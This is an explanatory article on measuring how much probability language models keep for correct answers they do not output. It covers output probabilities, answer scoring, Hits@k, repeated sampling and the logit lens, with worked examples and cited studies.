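# Measuring how much probability a language model retains for correct answers it does not output

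## What it means for a model to keep probability on an answer it does not give

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a separate rule picks one. The pick can be wrong even when the correct answer has a substantial probability. Sometimes the correct answer has almost no probability in the final output, but researchers can still recover it from the network's intermediate computations. Several groups have tried to quantify what remains of the correct answer, but their numbers measure different things. Comparing them requires some understanding of how a model produces a word from a prompt.

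### How a model produces an answer

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. The running vector at a token position is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is a hidden state. In Llama2-7B-chat, which Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) examined in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers.

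A layer has two working parts. The attention module consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a weight for the current position and for every earlier one, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream. This is how the word "Australia" can influence the position from which the model predicts the next word. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately: it expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. Researchers attribute much of the retrieval of stored facts to the MLPs. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the update at layer $\ell$ is

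$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $a$ the output of the attention module and $m$ the output of the MLP. Both parts add to the stream, and neither erases it. The final hidden state is therefore the original token vector plus everything that any layer wrote, a decomposition that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat as central to the field in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. It matters here because a right answer written into the stream at layer 20 can lose in two ways. A later layer can write something that cancels it, or later layers can simply write more in favour of a rival.

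A model's layers do different things at different depths. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted and swapped layers in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and proposed four overlapping stages. In their account, early layers join tokens into words and names, and the next layers build up features of those entities with little visible progress towards predicting the next token. From about the halfway point, the model turns the features into candidate words, and the last layers sharpen the choice, partly by suppressing candidates. The researchers present this as a hypothesis with fuzzy boundaries between stages, and they expect particular tasks such as factual recall to follow their own sequences of steps. If the hypothesis is roughly right, a correct answer can form in the middle of the network and still lose probability near the end.

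After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the hidden state into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of only four words, that the prompt is "The capital of Australia is", and that the last layer produces these logits:

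| Token | Logit $z$ | $e^{z}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 403 | 0.12 |
| Sydney | 8 | 2,981 | 0.87 |
| Melbourne | 3 | 20 | 0.006 |
| the | 2 | 7 | 0.002 |

A decoding rule then picks the token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, so this model answers "Sydney" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would produce "Canberra" about once in eight or nine attempts. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the table unchanged, while 0.5 doubles the gap between the two cities' logits and lowers Canberra's probability to about 0.02. The network's computation is the same in every case, so "the model's answer" depends partly on the decoding rule.

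Retained probability is the probability that a named readout assigns to the correct answer, at a stated layer and position, in a run where the model outputs something else. Canberra's retained probability at the output is 0.12. Many studies instead report the logit difference, or margin, which is 6 − 8 = −2 for Canberra against Sydney. Unlike the margin, the probability depends on every token's logit, so if Melbourne's logit rose from 3 to 8, Canberra's probability would fall to about 0.06 while its margin against Sydney stayed at −2.

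### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Papers that describe a model as still "having" the right answer may be reporting any of four quantities. One is the probability just computed, which comes from the output distribution. It is the only one of the four that the model uses to generate its output, because the decoding rule acts on it.

Researchers can also get probabilities from an earlier layer by applying the unembedding to its hidden state. If this gave Canberra 0.6 at layer 20, the four probabilities at that layer would still sum to 1, but the model doesn't compute them in an ordinary run, so later layers never receive them. Barez and colleagues hold that such a reading shows at most what an observer can recover from the hidden state, which may differ from what the rest of the network uses. Lincroft and colleagues add that later layers may also rely on information that never appears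 as a top-ranked token.

A third kind of figure is the correct answer's rank when a classifier trained on hidden states scores each candidate for correctness. These scores need not sum to 1 over the candidates, and they can differ greatly from the output probabilities. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers per question from three open models at temperature 1. For 9% of the questions, their classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had never produced it. A token with Canberra's probability of 0.12 would appear about 120 times in 1,000 draws. An answer that never appears probably has a probability below about 0.003, however highly the classifier ranks it.

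The last quantity comes from intervening. A researcher takes a run in which the model answers correctly, copies some of its activations into the failing run, and measures how far the output moves. With $M$ for the margin, the usual formula is

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{wrong}}}{M_{\text{right}} - M_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Suppose a reworded prompt gives Canberra a margin of +3, and copying one hidden state from that run into the failing run moves its margin from −2 to 0. The copied state restores 2 points of the 5-point gap, a share of 0.4. This share measures the effect of the copied state and is not a probability. Barez and colleagues warn that it can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and that it becomes erratic when the two original runs hardly differ.

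No standard metric relates these quantities to one another. Barez and colleagues list the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent problem in the field, with methods scored in units that cannot be converted into one another. A claim such as "the model retained 40% of the right answer" is therefore meaningless without the readout, the layer, the position and the candidates the answer was compared with.

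### Four ways to be wrong

In the Canberra example, the 0.12 for Canberra in the final row could be what remains of a strong signal from the middle layers. It could equally come from a mild preference for any Australian city, without any knowledge that Canberra is the capital.

In the simplest case, the model never retrieves the answer. Jiang and colleagues asked Llama2-7B-chat for the same facts in different wordings and compared successful and failed runs. The model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics. When asked "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it replied that this was not clear from the biographical information, and the decoded probability of the right token stayed low at every layer. Across the dataset, the right token ranked first at some intermediate layer in about 31% of failed runs on average, compared with 78%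 of successful ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most failures on known facts occur because the model does not extract the fact at all. The study covers only one model, from 2023, and a fact that this decoding method does not detect may still be present in another form.

Retrieval can also be too weak. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes small networks given more facts than their vectors could keep separate, so the stored facts overlapped and the readout returned a blend. In one such network, the probability split almost evenly between the correct attribute and other attributes of the same subject. When the network erred, the correct attribute had a median rank of 3 out of 4,096. Most errors matched the right subject with the wrong relation, much like naming Australia's largest city when asked for its capital.

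The correct answer may instead have a normal logit, but a wrong answer has a higher one. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) separates errors in which the early and middle MLPs supply no useful knowledge of the subject from errors in which they do, but later attention heads select the wrong attribute. In the second group, the subject is often more strongly associated with the false answer than with the true one. Sydney is also more famous than Canberra, and *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that in roughly 40 to 70% of wrong answers the model named an entity more popular than the correct one. The final logits alone, 6 for Canberra and 8 for Sydney, don't show whether Canberra's is too low or Sydney's is too high. Finding out requires comparing them with another run or examining the earlier layers.

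The rival answer can come from the prompt instead of the training data. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models prompts that assigned values to keys, such as apple to one and banana to another, then inserted hundreds of filler tokens and asked for one of the values. They measured two margins. The first is the score of the best candidate answer minus the score of the best token that is not a candidate. In the Canberra example, that is Sydney against "the", or 8 − 2 = 6, so the model names a city. The second is the score of the correct candidate minus the score of its best rival, which is −2 in the same example. In the key-value task, the model named the wrong candidate in 65 to 100% of errors, depending on the model and the distance. On such errors in Qwen2.5-3B, at a distance of 256 tokens, a classifier reading the last layer identified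 the correct value 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing.

Finally, a model can favor the right answer internally but fail to choose it at the last decision step. Sampling is a trivial case. If the logits of Canberra and Sydney were swapped, a random draw would still return "Sydney" about one time in eight. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a less trivial case. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, was asked whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises in 1,200 trials, half of them valid. It answered YES every time. Yet a linear classifier on its layer-18 hidden states, tested on logical structures it had not seen in training, gave the right verdict in about 90% of trials.

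Most of that information had also reached the output. The margin of YES over NO was positive in every trial, but it tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid. A randomly chosen valid trial had a larger margin than a randomly chosen invalid one 89% of the time (an AUC of 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing). Moving the cut-off from zero to a fitted value raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. A researcher who looked at a single invalid trial would have seen an ordinary wrong answer, because the retained verdict is visible only when comparing margins across trials.

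Some apparent errors come from how a model presents its answer. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning but got wrong afterwards under exact string matching. Format or verbosity caused 77% of these errors, and a prompt with four worked examples recovered correct answers to 90% of the 300 questions.

### Ignorance and non-expression

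These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A model that lacks a fact needs more training data, more capacity or an outside source, or should decline to answer. If the model has the fact but fails to give it, a different prompt, more reasoning before the answer or an adjustment to the output may be enough.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tested this directly on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They generated six answers to each question, counted the fact as known if all six were right and as unknown if none was, and excluded the rest. When they slightly altered the prompts, the models answered 4 to 24% of the known questions wrongly. One altered prompt only asked for factual and precise answers, yet under it Mistral-7B wrongly placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean. Adding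 an instruction to be factual regardless of any issues in the text corrected between 9 and 51% of the errors on known facts, depending on the model and setting, and at most 3.2% of the errors on unknown ones. Part of this contrast comes from the selection, since the models had already answered the known questions correctly under another prompt. The more useful result for deciding where to direct effort is that the instruction corrected almost none of the errors on unknown facts.

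In larger models, a greater share of failures seems to come from not expressing stored facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when shown the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, two of them with subject and object reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% without intermediate reasoning. Reasoning before the answer recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models stored but could not give directly. The storage test is easier by design, since a model can pass it by succeeding on either of two prompts but must succeed on all four questions to count as knowing a fact. This widens the gap between storage and recall, though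 it would not by itself explain why reasoning closes so much of it.

Both studies infer what information a model has from its answers to other prompts. Measuring the probability the model assigned to the correct answer in the failed run would remove the need to find a wording that elicits that answer, although whoever measures it must already know the correct answer.

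## Correct answers in the model's own output probabilities

The output distribution is the easiest place to look for a retained answer because it requires only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. Any method that uses the model's internal states therefore has to improve on it. If a classifier on hidden states detects the right answer in 70% of failed runs, but the output probabilities already reveal it in 65%, the classifier adds little.

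A model's output logits can contain information beyond its answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models, asked whether a given object was present, and trained classifiers on the logits of the first answer token. The top two logits, for "yes" and "no", mostly carried information that affects the answer, such as noise in the image. With more of the top logits, the classifiers could also predict the object's material and size, which the question had not mentioned. The main obstacle to using output probabilities is access, since many commercial interfaces provide them for only the 20 highest-ranked tokens. Calderon and colleagues could not get token probabilities for most proprietary models, so they sampled eight responses per question instead.

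### Scoring a whole answer

Most answers are longer than one token. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $a$ made of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the probability of the answer is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(a \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

A researcher can compute an answer's probability without having the model generate it. In a procedure called teacher forcing, the researcher appends the answer to the prompt, runs the model once over the whole text, and reads the probability of each answer token given the text before it. If a two-token answer has a probability of 0.4 for the first token and 0.5 for the second given the first, the answer's probability is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.

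Each further token multiplies the product by a number no greater than 1, so the raw score favours short answers. A common correction takes the geometric mean over the tokens, as *LUMOS* (2026) does when it tracks facts from training data to model outputs:

$$P_{\text{norm}}(a \mid x) = P(a \mid x)^{1/n}$$

The two-token answer then scores $\sqrt{0.20} \approx 0.45$. A one-token wrong answer with a probability of 0.30 would have a higher raw score but a lower normalised score. Greedy decoding would start with the 0.4 token and could go on to produce the right answer, even though the wrong answer is more probable as a whole.

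Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that only the unnormalised scores are the model's true probabilities. In 100 draws at temperature 1, the two-token answer would appear about 20 times, not 45. Retained probability should therefore be the raw product of the token probabilities, and normalisation is for ranking candidates of different lengths.

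There is no agreed way to correct for answer length, even when the scores are used only for ranking. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes dividing the log-probability by the answer's length in bytes, so that the score does not depend on how a particular model splits words. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed evaluation standard, objects that a single model splits all the candidates by the same rules, and that dividing by the number of characters favours "yes" over "no" because "no" is shorter. For example, if both words have a probability of 0.5, per-character scoring gives "yes" 0.79 and "no" 0.71. Such choices can also affect comparisons between models. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models under two setups that differed in normalisation, question format, metric and averaging, and the setups ranked the models in largely opposite orders.

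### One answer, several wordings

A correct answer can be phrased in several ways, and the phrasings share its probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this problem its name. In one of its examples, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Bathtub" is not listed, but it is a good answer and a much more common word than "whirlpool bath", so it takes probability away from "whirlpool bath", the only sensible option. Phrasings that differ only in capitalisation also split the probability.

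Their remedy divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is", so that answers are not penalised for rare wording. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33% to 58%, but lowered it on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, from 58% to 54%. The ratio may help to pick the best option, but it can exceed 1 and does not measure how much probability the right answer kept.

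For that, the direct method is to add up the accepted wordings:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) = \sum_{a \in A} P(a \mid x)$$

where $A$ is the set of wordings that count as correct. Suppose a model gets the question "What is the most populous nation in North America?" and distributes its probability like this:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Canada | 0.30 |
| United States (with or without "of America") | 0.25 |
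| USA | 0.15 |
| America | 0.05 |
| anything else | 0.25 |

If each wording starts with a different token, greedy decoding returns "Canada". The most probable correct wording has a probability of 0.25, but the correct wordings together have 0.45, more than "Canada" has.

The sum is valid only if no wording is the beginning of another. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) state this condition in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. The 0.25 for "United States" already includes the cases in which the model goes on to write "of America", so adding the longer name's probability would count those cases twice.

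Nobody can list every wording of an answer, but the total probability of the unlisted ones can be bounded. In the table, 0.25 of the probability is unclassified, so the correct answer has at least 0.45 and at most 0.70. Wiegreffe and colleagues apply the same reasoning to multiple choice. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 remains for all other strings, and "whirlpool bath" would still rank first if all of it went to "puddle". For instruction-tuned models that saw the options and two worked examples, they found that competing wordings could have affected at most 5% of predictions. Open questions have no such list of options, so competing wordings remain a problem there.

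The paper's title refers to a separate result. Showing the options in the prompt raised the total probability that every model gave to the listed answers, but accuracy fell substantially in two older models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie.

How researchers collect the different wordings of an answer depends on its length. For a one-word judgement, *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the capitalised and space-prefixed spellings of "yes", and does the same for "no". For longer answers, *SePer* (2025) samples responses, uses a second model to group those that mean the same, and estimates the probability of the group that matches the reference answer. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) notes that rewording the question can change the total probability even after all equivalent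 phrases have been combined.

### When the first token is not the answer

Many studies look only at the first token of the answer, which saves work but creates two problems. First, different answers can share a first token, so a probability of 0.3 on "San" could belong to San Francisco, San Diego or San Jose. Second, a model can produce the correct first token and still get the full answer wrong. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) adjusted the final hidden state of eight models at the moment of answering to favour the correct first token. The models then produced that token in 83 to 93% of the failed cases, but the full answer was right in only 31 to 38%.

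The other problem is that a model may begin its reply with a word such as "The" or "Sure" instead of an option letter. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) checked whether the option letter with the highest first-token probability matched the option chosen in the model's written reply. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two differed on 51% of questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The model's accuracy was 41% by the written reply and 35% by the first token. The mismatch fell to 13% in the 70-billion-parameter version. Both models date from 2023.

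*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B-it gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems. When the researchers forced it to start with lower-ranked tokens, down to one with a probability of about 0.0000003, it solved nearly as many problems. Its first-token probabilities reflect how it usually phrases its opening and are almost useless for predicting whether the answer will be right.

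One solution is to make the model answer immediately. Ruscio and Thompson placed three worked examples before every question, and in each of their eight models at least 96% of the fully correct responses then began with an accepted answer token. Another is to add the probability of giving the answer after an introductory phrase. Suppose a chat model has a 0.05 probability of starting with "Canberra" and a 0.80 probability of starting with "The capital of Australia is", after which "Canberra" has a probability of 0.30. The combined probability is 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.29, almost six times the first-token probability.

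The probability of a correct answer is harder to measure when a model reasons before answering, because that probability depends on the long reasoning before the answer. *LUMOS* scores the answer after the reasoning that the model generated. The result applies only to that chain of reasoning, and a different chain could give the same answer a very different probability.

### Hits@k: is the answer near the top?

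Instead of adding up probabilities, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, ask whether the right answer is anywhere among the model's leading candidates:

$$\text{Hits@}k = \frac{\text{questions with a correct token among the } k \text{ highest logits}}{\text{all questions}}$$

Their opening example is a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while giving Olympia a high score. They tested nine open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The questions came from *Head-to-Tail* (2023), a benchmark that covers general knowledge from DBpedia, films from IMDB and books from Goodreads. It divides the entities in each subject into head, torso and tail by popularity.

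For Llama3-8B, the top token matched the correct answer in 17.2% of DBpedia questions. The share rises steeply as the list gets longer:

| Llama3-8B, Hits@k | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia, popular entities | 48.3% | 61.3% | 83.4% | 90.5% |
| DBpedia, obscure entities | 36.9% | 49.5% | 76.6% | 87.1% |
| Goodreads, obscure entities | 16.3% | 39.2% | 58.6% | 65.6% |

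The paper's text gives 57.9% for DBpedia at k = 5, which is higher than any of the three DBpedia values in its detailed results. The scores also cover all questions, without a separate figure for those the model answered wrongly or with "unsure". Subtracting the 17.2% suggests that a matching token ranked second to fifth for roughly 20 to 31% of questions.

Tao and colleagues instructed the models to reply "unsure" if they did not know the answer, and included an example with that reply to a question about an invented country. More than half of Llama3-8B's replies on DBpedia were uninformative, meaning "unsure", blank or repetitive. In some of these cases, the right answer ranked second or third among the candidate tokens. The researchers therefore removed "unsure", blanks, very short tokens and stop words from the candidates, appended the highest-ranked remaining token to the prompt, and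 let the model continue.

On popular DBpedia entities, filtering out "unsure" replies raised the share of correct answers from 11.2 to 23.0% in Llama3-70B, from 9.8 to 13.6% in Llama3-8B and from 16.5 to 16.7% in Mistral-7B. Llama2-70B did not improve on popular films. Tao and colleagues conclude that permission to say "unsure" hides correct answers, and the Llama3-70B result supports them. But *Head-to-Tail* offered "unsure" to reduce false answers, and reported that it did so significantly. "Unsure" replies made up a large part of Llama3-8B's output, yet filtering them out gained only 3.8 points, so most of the answers it was forced to give instead were presumably wrong.

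The gain is also far smaller than one would expect from Hits@k. Llama3-8B's top five tokens included a match for 48.3% of popular DBpedia questions, but the model answered only 13.6% correctly after filtering.

### Lucky guesses and how to rule them out

The difference may arise because many hits are accidental. A model that has learned only that the answer is a US state could include all fifty names in its top 100 tokens. The matching rule makes accidental hits more likely because it counts a token as correct if it shares three consecutive characters with the answer, so "and" would match Poland and "king" would match Washington.

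Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest model, had a higher Hits@100 than Llama2-70B on the popular DBpedia questions (75.3% against 70.5%), even though it answered only 1.2% of them correctly, compared with 16.0% for Llama2-70B. Tao and colleagues interpret such reversals as evidence that the metric captures knowledge that accuracy misses, but differences in vocabulary size could also produce them. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The Qwen2 and Llama 3 vocabularies are several times larger and contain longer pieces of words, which are more likely to share three characters with an answer.

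The study has no control for chance, but a researcher could easily add one by applying the same matching rule to wrong answers of the same type and similar popularity, such as the capitals of other states. If the correct capital were in the top 100 for 90% of questions and a random other capital for 80%, only the 10-point difference would be evidence about the particular fact. Ruscio and Thompson use a stricter version on intermediate layers, where the correct token must outscore up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. With eight other answers, random scores would pass that test about once in nine attempts.

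The correction can be large in research on memorised text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages from its training data, and it reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly in 7.5% of cases. The rate was 1.8% for comparable passages written after training ended, which it could not have memorised. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore due to the text being predictable. With 50-token continuations, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Hits@k accepts a single-token fragment, so its chance rate is likely to be much higher than that of a 10-token match.

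Rank is also a poor guide to probability. The token that Gemma4-31B-it ranked twentieth in the mathematics experiment would count as a hit at k = 20, even though its probability was about one in three million.

### Repeated sampling

When an interface returns only text, researchers can ask the same question many times and count the correct replies. Sampling has the advantage that every wording and every opening counts automatically, as long as the grader recognises it. Its weakness is rare answers. If an answer has probability $p$ on each independent draw, the chance that $n$ draws all miss it is

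$$P(\text{never seen}) = (1-p)^n$$

| Probability of the answer | Missed in 8 draws | Missed in 100 draws | Missed in 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% | under 0.01% | practically never |
| 0.01 | 92% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.0001 | over 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per question, but that many samples would still miss an answer with a probability of 0.001 more than a third of the time. Seeing such an answer at least once with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 samples. In general, an answer with probability $p$ takes about $3/p$ samples.

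Sampling estimates the model's own distribution only at a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded. If a token has a probability of 0.01 and its only rival has 0.99, lowering the temperature to 0.7 reduces the token's probability to about 0.0014, so finding it takes about seven times as many samples on average.

Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) used that temperature in the largest study of this kind, *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. They tested five open models of 8 to 120 billion parameters on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and English, with eight samples per question. They labelled a fact unknown if fewer than a quarter of the samples were right, and 67 to 93% of facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. For 91 to 98% of these unknown facts, no sample contained the right answer, so they conclude that the models hold few correct answers that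 they don't express.

Eight misses on a single fact prove little, since an answer with a probability of 0.3 would still be missed all eight times in about 6% of cases. Hundreds of thousands of facts give much stronger evidence. If all the unknown facts had the same probability of a correct reply, that probability would have to be roughly 0.3 to 1.2% to produce these figures. A better decoding rule could therefore recover little, at least for obscure facts about Arab culture in models of this size, though correct answers may still have very small probabilities.

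Teacher forcing can measure probabilities too small to detect by sampling, and these are not always noise. Cooper and colleagues scored 50-token passages of *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, and compared them with passages from a later book by the same author. Passages covering 68.5% of the novel had probabilities above $10^{-21}$. No comparable passage of the later book exceeded that level after they removed quotations from older texts. A passage at that threshold has a geometric mean probability of 0.38 per token, but generating it even once would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts. With 100,000 attempts, the model would reliably reproduce only 12.3% of the novel.

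## The logit lens: reading a prediction from every layer

The model computes its output distribution from the last hidden state alone. That distribution gives Canberra a probability of 0.12, but it does not show whether Canberra was the most likely answer at an earlier layer. The logit lens takes the steps that turn the last hidden state into probabilities and applies them to earlier hidden states, so a researcher can follow Canberra's probability from layer to layer. The method needs no training and only one run of the model, but it requires access to the weights.

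In the blog post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the method on GPT-2, a model with 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In the earliest layers, the top guesses were often nonsense or just words of the right grammatical kind. By the middle layers, the model's final output token was usually among the leading candidates, which the later layers reordered. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for instance, intermediate layers favoured "oreceptor", but the final output was "oregressive". The post mostly tracked the token that the model output. To measure retained probability, a researcher instead tracks the correct token in runs where the model outputs a different one.

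### The procedure

For a question with a one-token answer, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save every layer's hidden state at the last prompt token, the position from which the model predicts the answer.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to each saved state. This rescales the vector to a standard size, which the model itself does just before the unembedding.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding to get one logit per vocabulary token.
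4. Apply the softmax to turn the logits into probabilities.
5. Record the probability and rank of the correct token at each layer, and do the same for its main rival.

In symbols, the distribution at layer $\ell$ is

$$p_\ell = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U \operatorname{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding.

The final hidden state is $h_\ell$ plus everything that later layers add. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that the logit lens amounts to setting those additions to zero. The reading at layer 20 is therefore what the model would output if the later layers added nothing. The model was trained with those layers in place, so nothing forced the layer-20 state into a form that the unembedding could use.

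It is a little surprising that the method works, and nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why it does. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a given direction in the vector tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees that the lens will work. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer, compensate for it in later computations and produce exactly the same outputs, but the lens would then return nonsense.

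Two choices affect the numbers, and the first is which tokens to count as the answer. As with output probabilities, this can mean adding up the probabilities of several forms of one answer. For the Qwen models, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) counts the Chinese equivalents of "yes" and "no" along with the English spellings, because a model trained on two languages may give more probability to the word in either language in its middle layers.

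The other choice is whether to compute probabilities over the whole vocabulary or only over the possible answers. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), which examines fake-news detectors that answer A or B, reports both. In the middle layers, the top token in the full vocabulary was often an ordinary word rather than an answer letter. Restricting the probabilities to the answers removes such words, but it can inflate tiny differences. If the only possible answers are Canberra and Sydney, and their full-vocabulary probabilities at some layer are 0.0003 and 0.0001, the restricted probability of Canberra is 0.75.

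At the last layer, the lens must reproduce the model's actual output probabilities. This is easy to check and worth checking every time. The first version of *Semantic Gravity Wells*, a study of forbidden words, failed this check because its code applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer. For the revised version, Rana (2026) corrected the error, reran all the experiments and added the check for every prompt.

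### Reading the curve

Suppose that the lens gives these logits for the Canberra prompt at layer 20. The final logits are the ones from the earlier example.

| Token | Logit, layer 20 | Probability, layer 20 | Final logit | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 5 | 0.70 | 6 | 0.12 |
| Sydney | 4 | 0.26 | 8 | 0.87 |
| Melbourne | 2 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.006 |
| the | 1 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.002 |

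Four numbers summarise such a run. The first two are the peak, which is the correct answer's highest probability at any layer, and the final value, which is its probability at the output. If Canberra peaks at layer 20, these are 0.70 and 0.12. The third is their ratio, 0.12 / 0.70 ≈ 0.17, which is the share of the peak that remains at the output. The fourth is the layer at which the rival's probability overtakes the correct answer's and stays higher until the end. Here that happens after layer 20, and finding the exact layer would require readings from the layers in between.

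The ratio means little without the peak, because a token that falls from 0.002 to 0.001 also keeps half of its peak. But the peak is the largest of several dozen readings, so random fluctuation will sometimes make it high. Computing the same peak for a wrong answer of the same type, such as Melbourne, gives some idea of how high a peak can get by chance.

Canberra's probability fell from 0.70 to 0.12 because Sydney's logit rose by three points more than the others. Canberra's own logit rose from 5 to 6, and Melbourne and "the" also gained one point each. The softmax ignores any amount added equally to every logit, so this shared one-point gain did not affect the probabilities. Canberra's lead stayed at 3 points over Melbourne and 4 points over "the".

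Canberra's final probability would also be 0.12 if its logit had dropped from 5 to about 2.2 while the other three stayed at their layer-20 values. In that case, something did act against Canberra. The term "late suppression" commonly covers both situations, because it requires only that the correct answer's decoded probability falls in the last layers. To distinguish them, a researcher has to look at the logits, preferably those of uninvolved words as well as the rival's.

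### Misleading examples in the prompt

The best-known early study to use the lens on wrong answers is *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), which examined models that copy mistakes from their prompts. The researchers gave 11 models prompts containing up to 40 worked examples from 14 text-classification datasets. Some prompts had only correctly labelled examples, while in others the labels were consistently swapped, so that in a two-label task, for example, every positive review was labelled "negative". GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 28 percentage points less accurate with 40 swapped examples than with correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the swapped label over the other wrong ones, which suggests it was imitating the pattern and not just getting confused.

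Halawi and colleagues used the lens to find where prompts with correct examples and prompts with swapped ones began to have different effects. Accuracy was about the same for both in the early layers, then diverged at nearly the same depth across datasets. For GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with swapped ones. Reading GPT-J's answer at layer 16 gave better accuracy than running the whole model on all but one dataset. They call this "overthinking".

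They also compared the full models with versions whose late layers they had set to zero, averaging over the 14 datasets:

| Model | Swapped labels, full model | Swapped labels, late layers removed | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

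Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gain is clear only for GPT-J. Even for GPT-J, removing the late layers closes only 10 points of a 28-point gap. The false examples affected the middle layers less, but the answers decoded from those layers were still much less accurate than the answers the model gives after correct examples.

The study measures accuracy on two-label tasks by counting an answer as correct if the right label's probability is higher than that label's median over the dataset. If a lens always leans towards "positive", this doesn't raise its accuracy, because the bias also raises the median for "positive".

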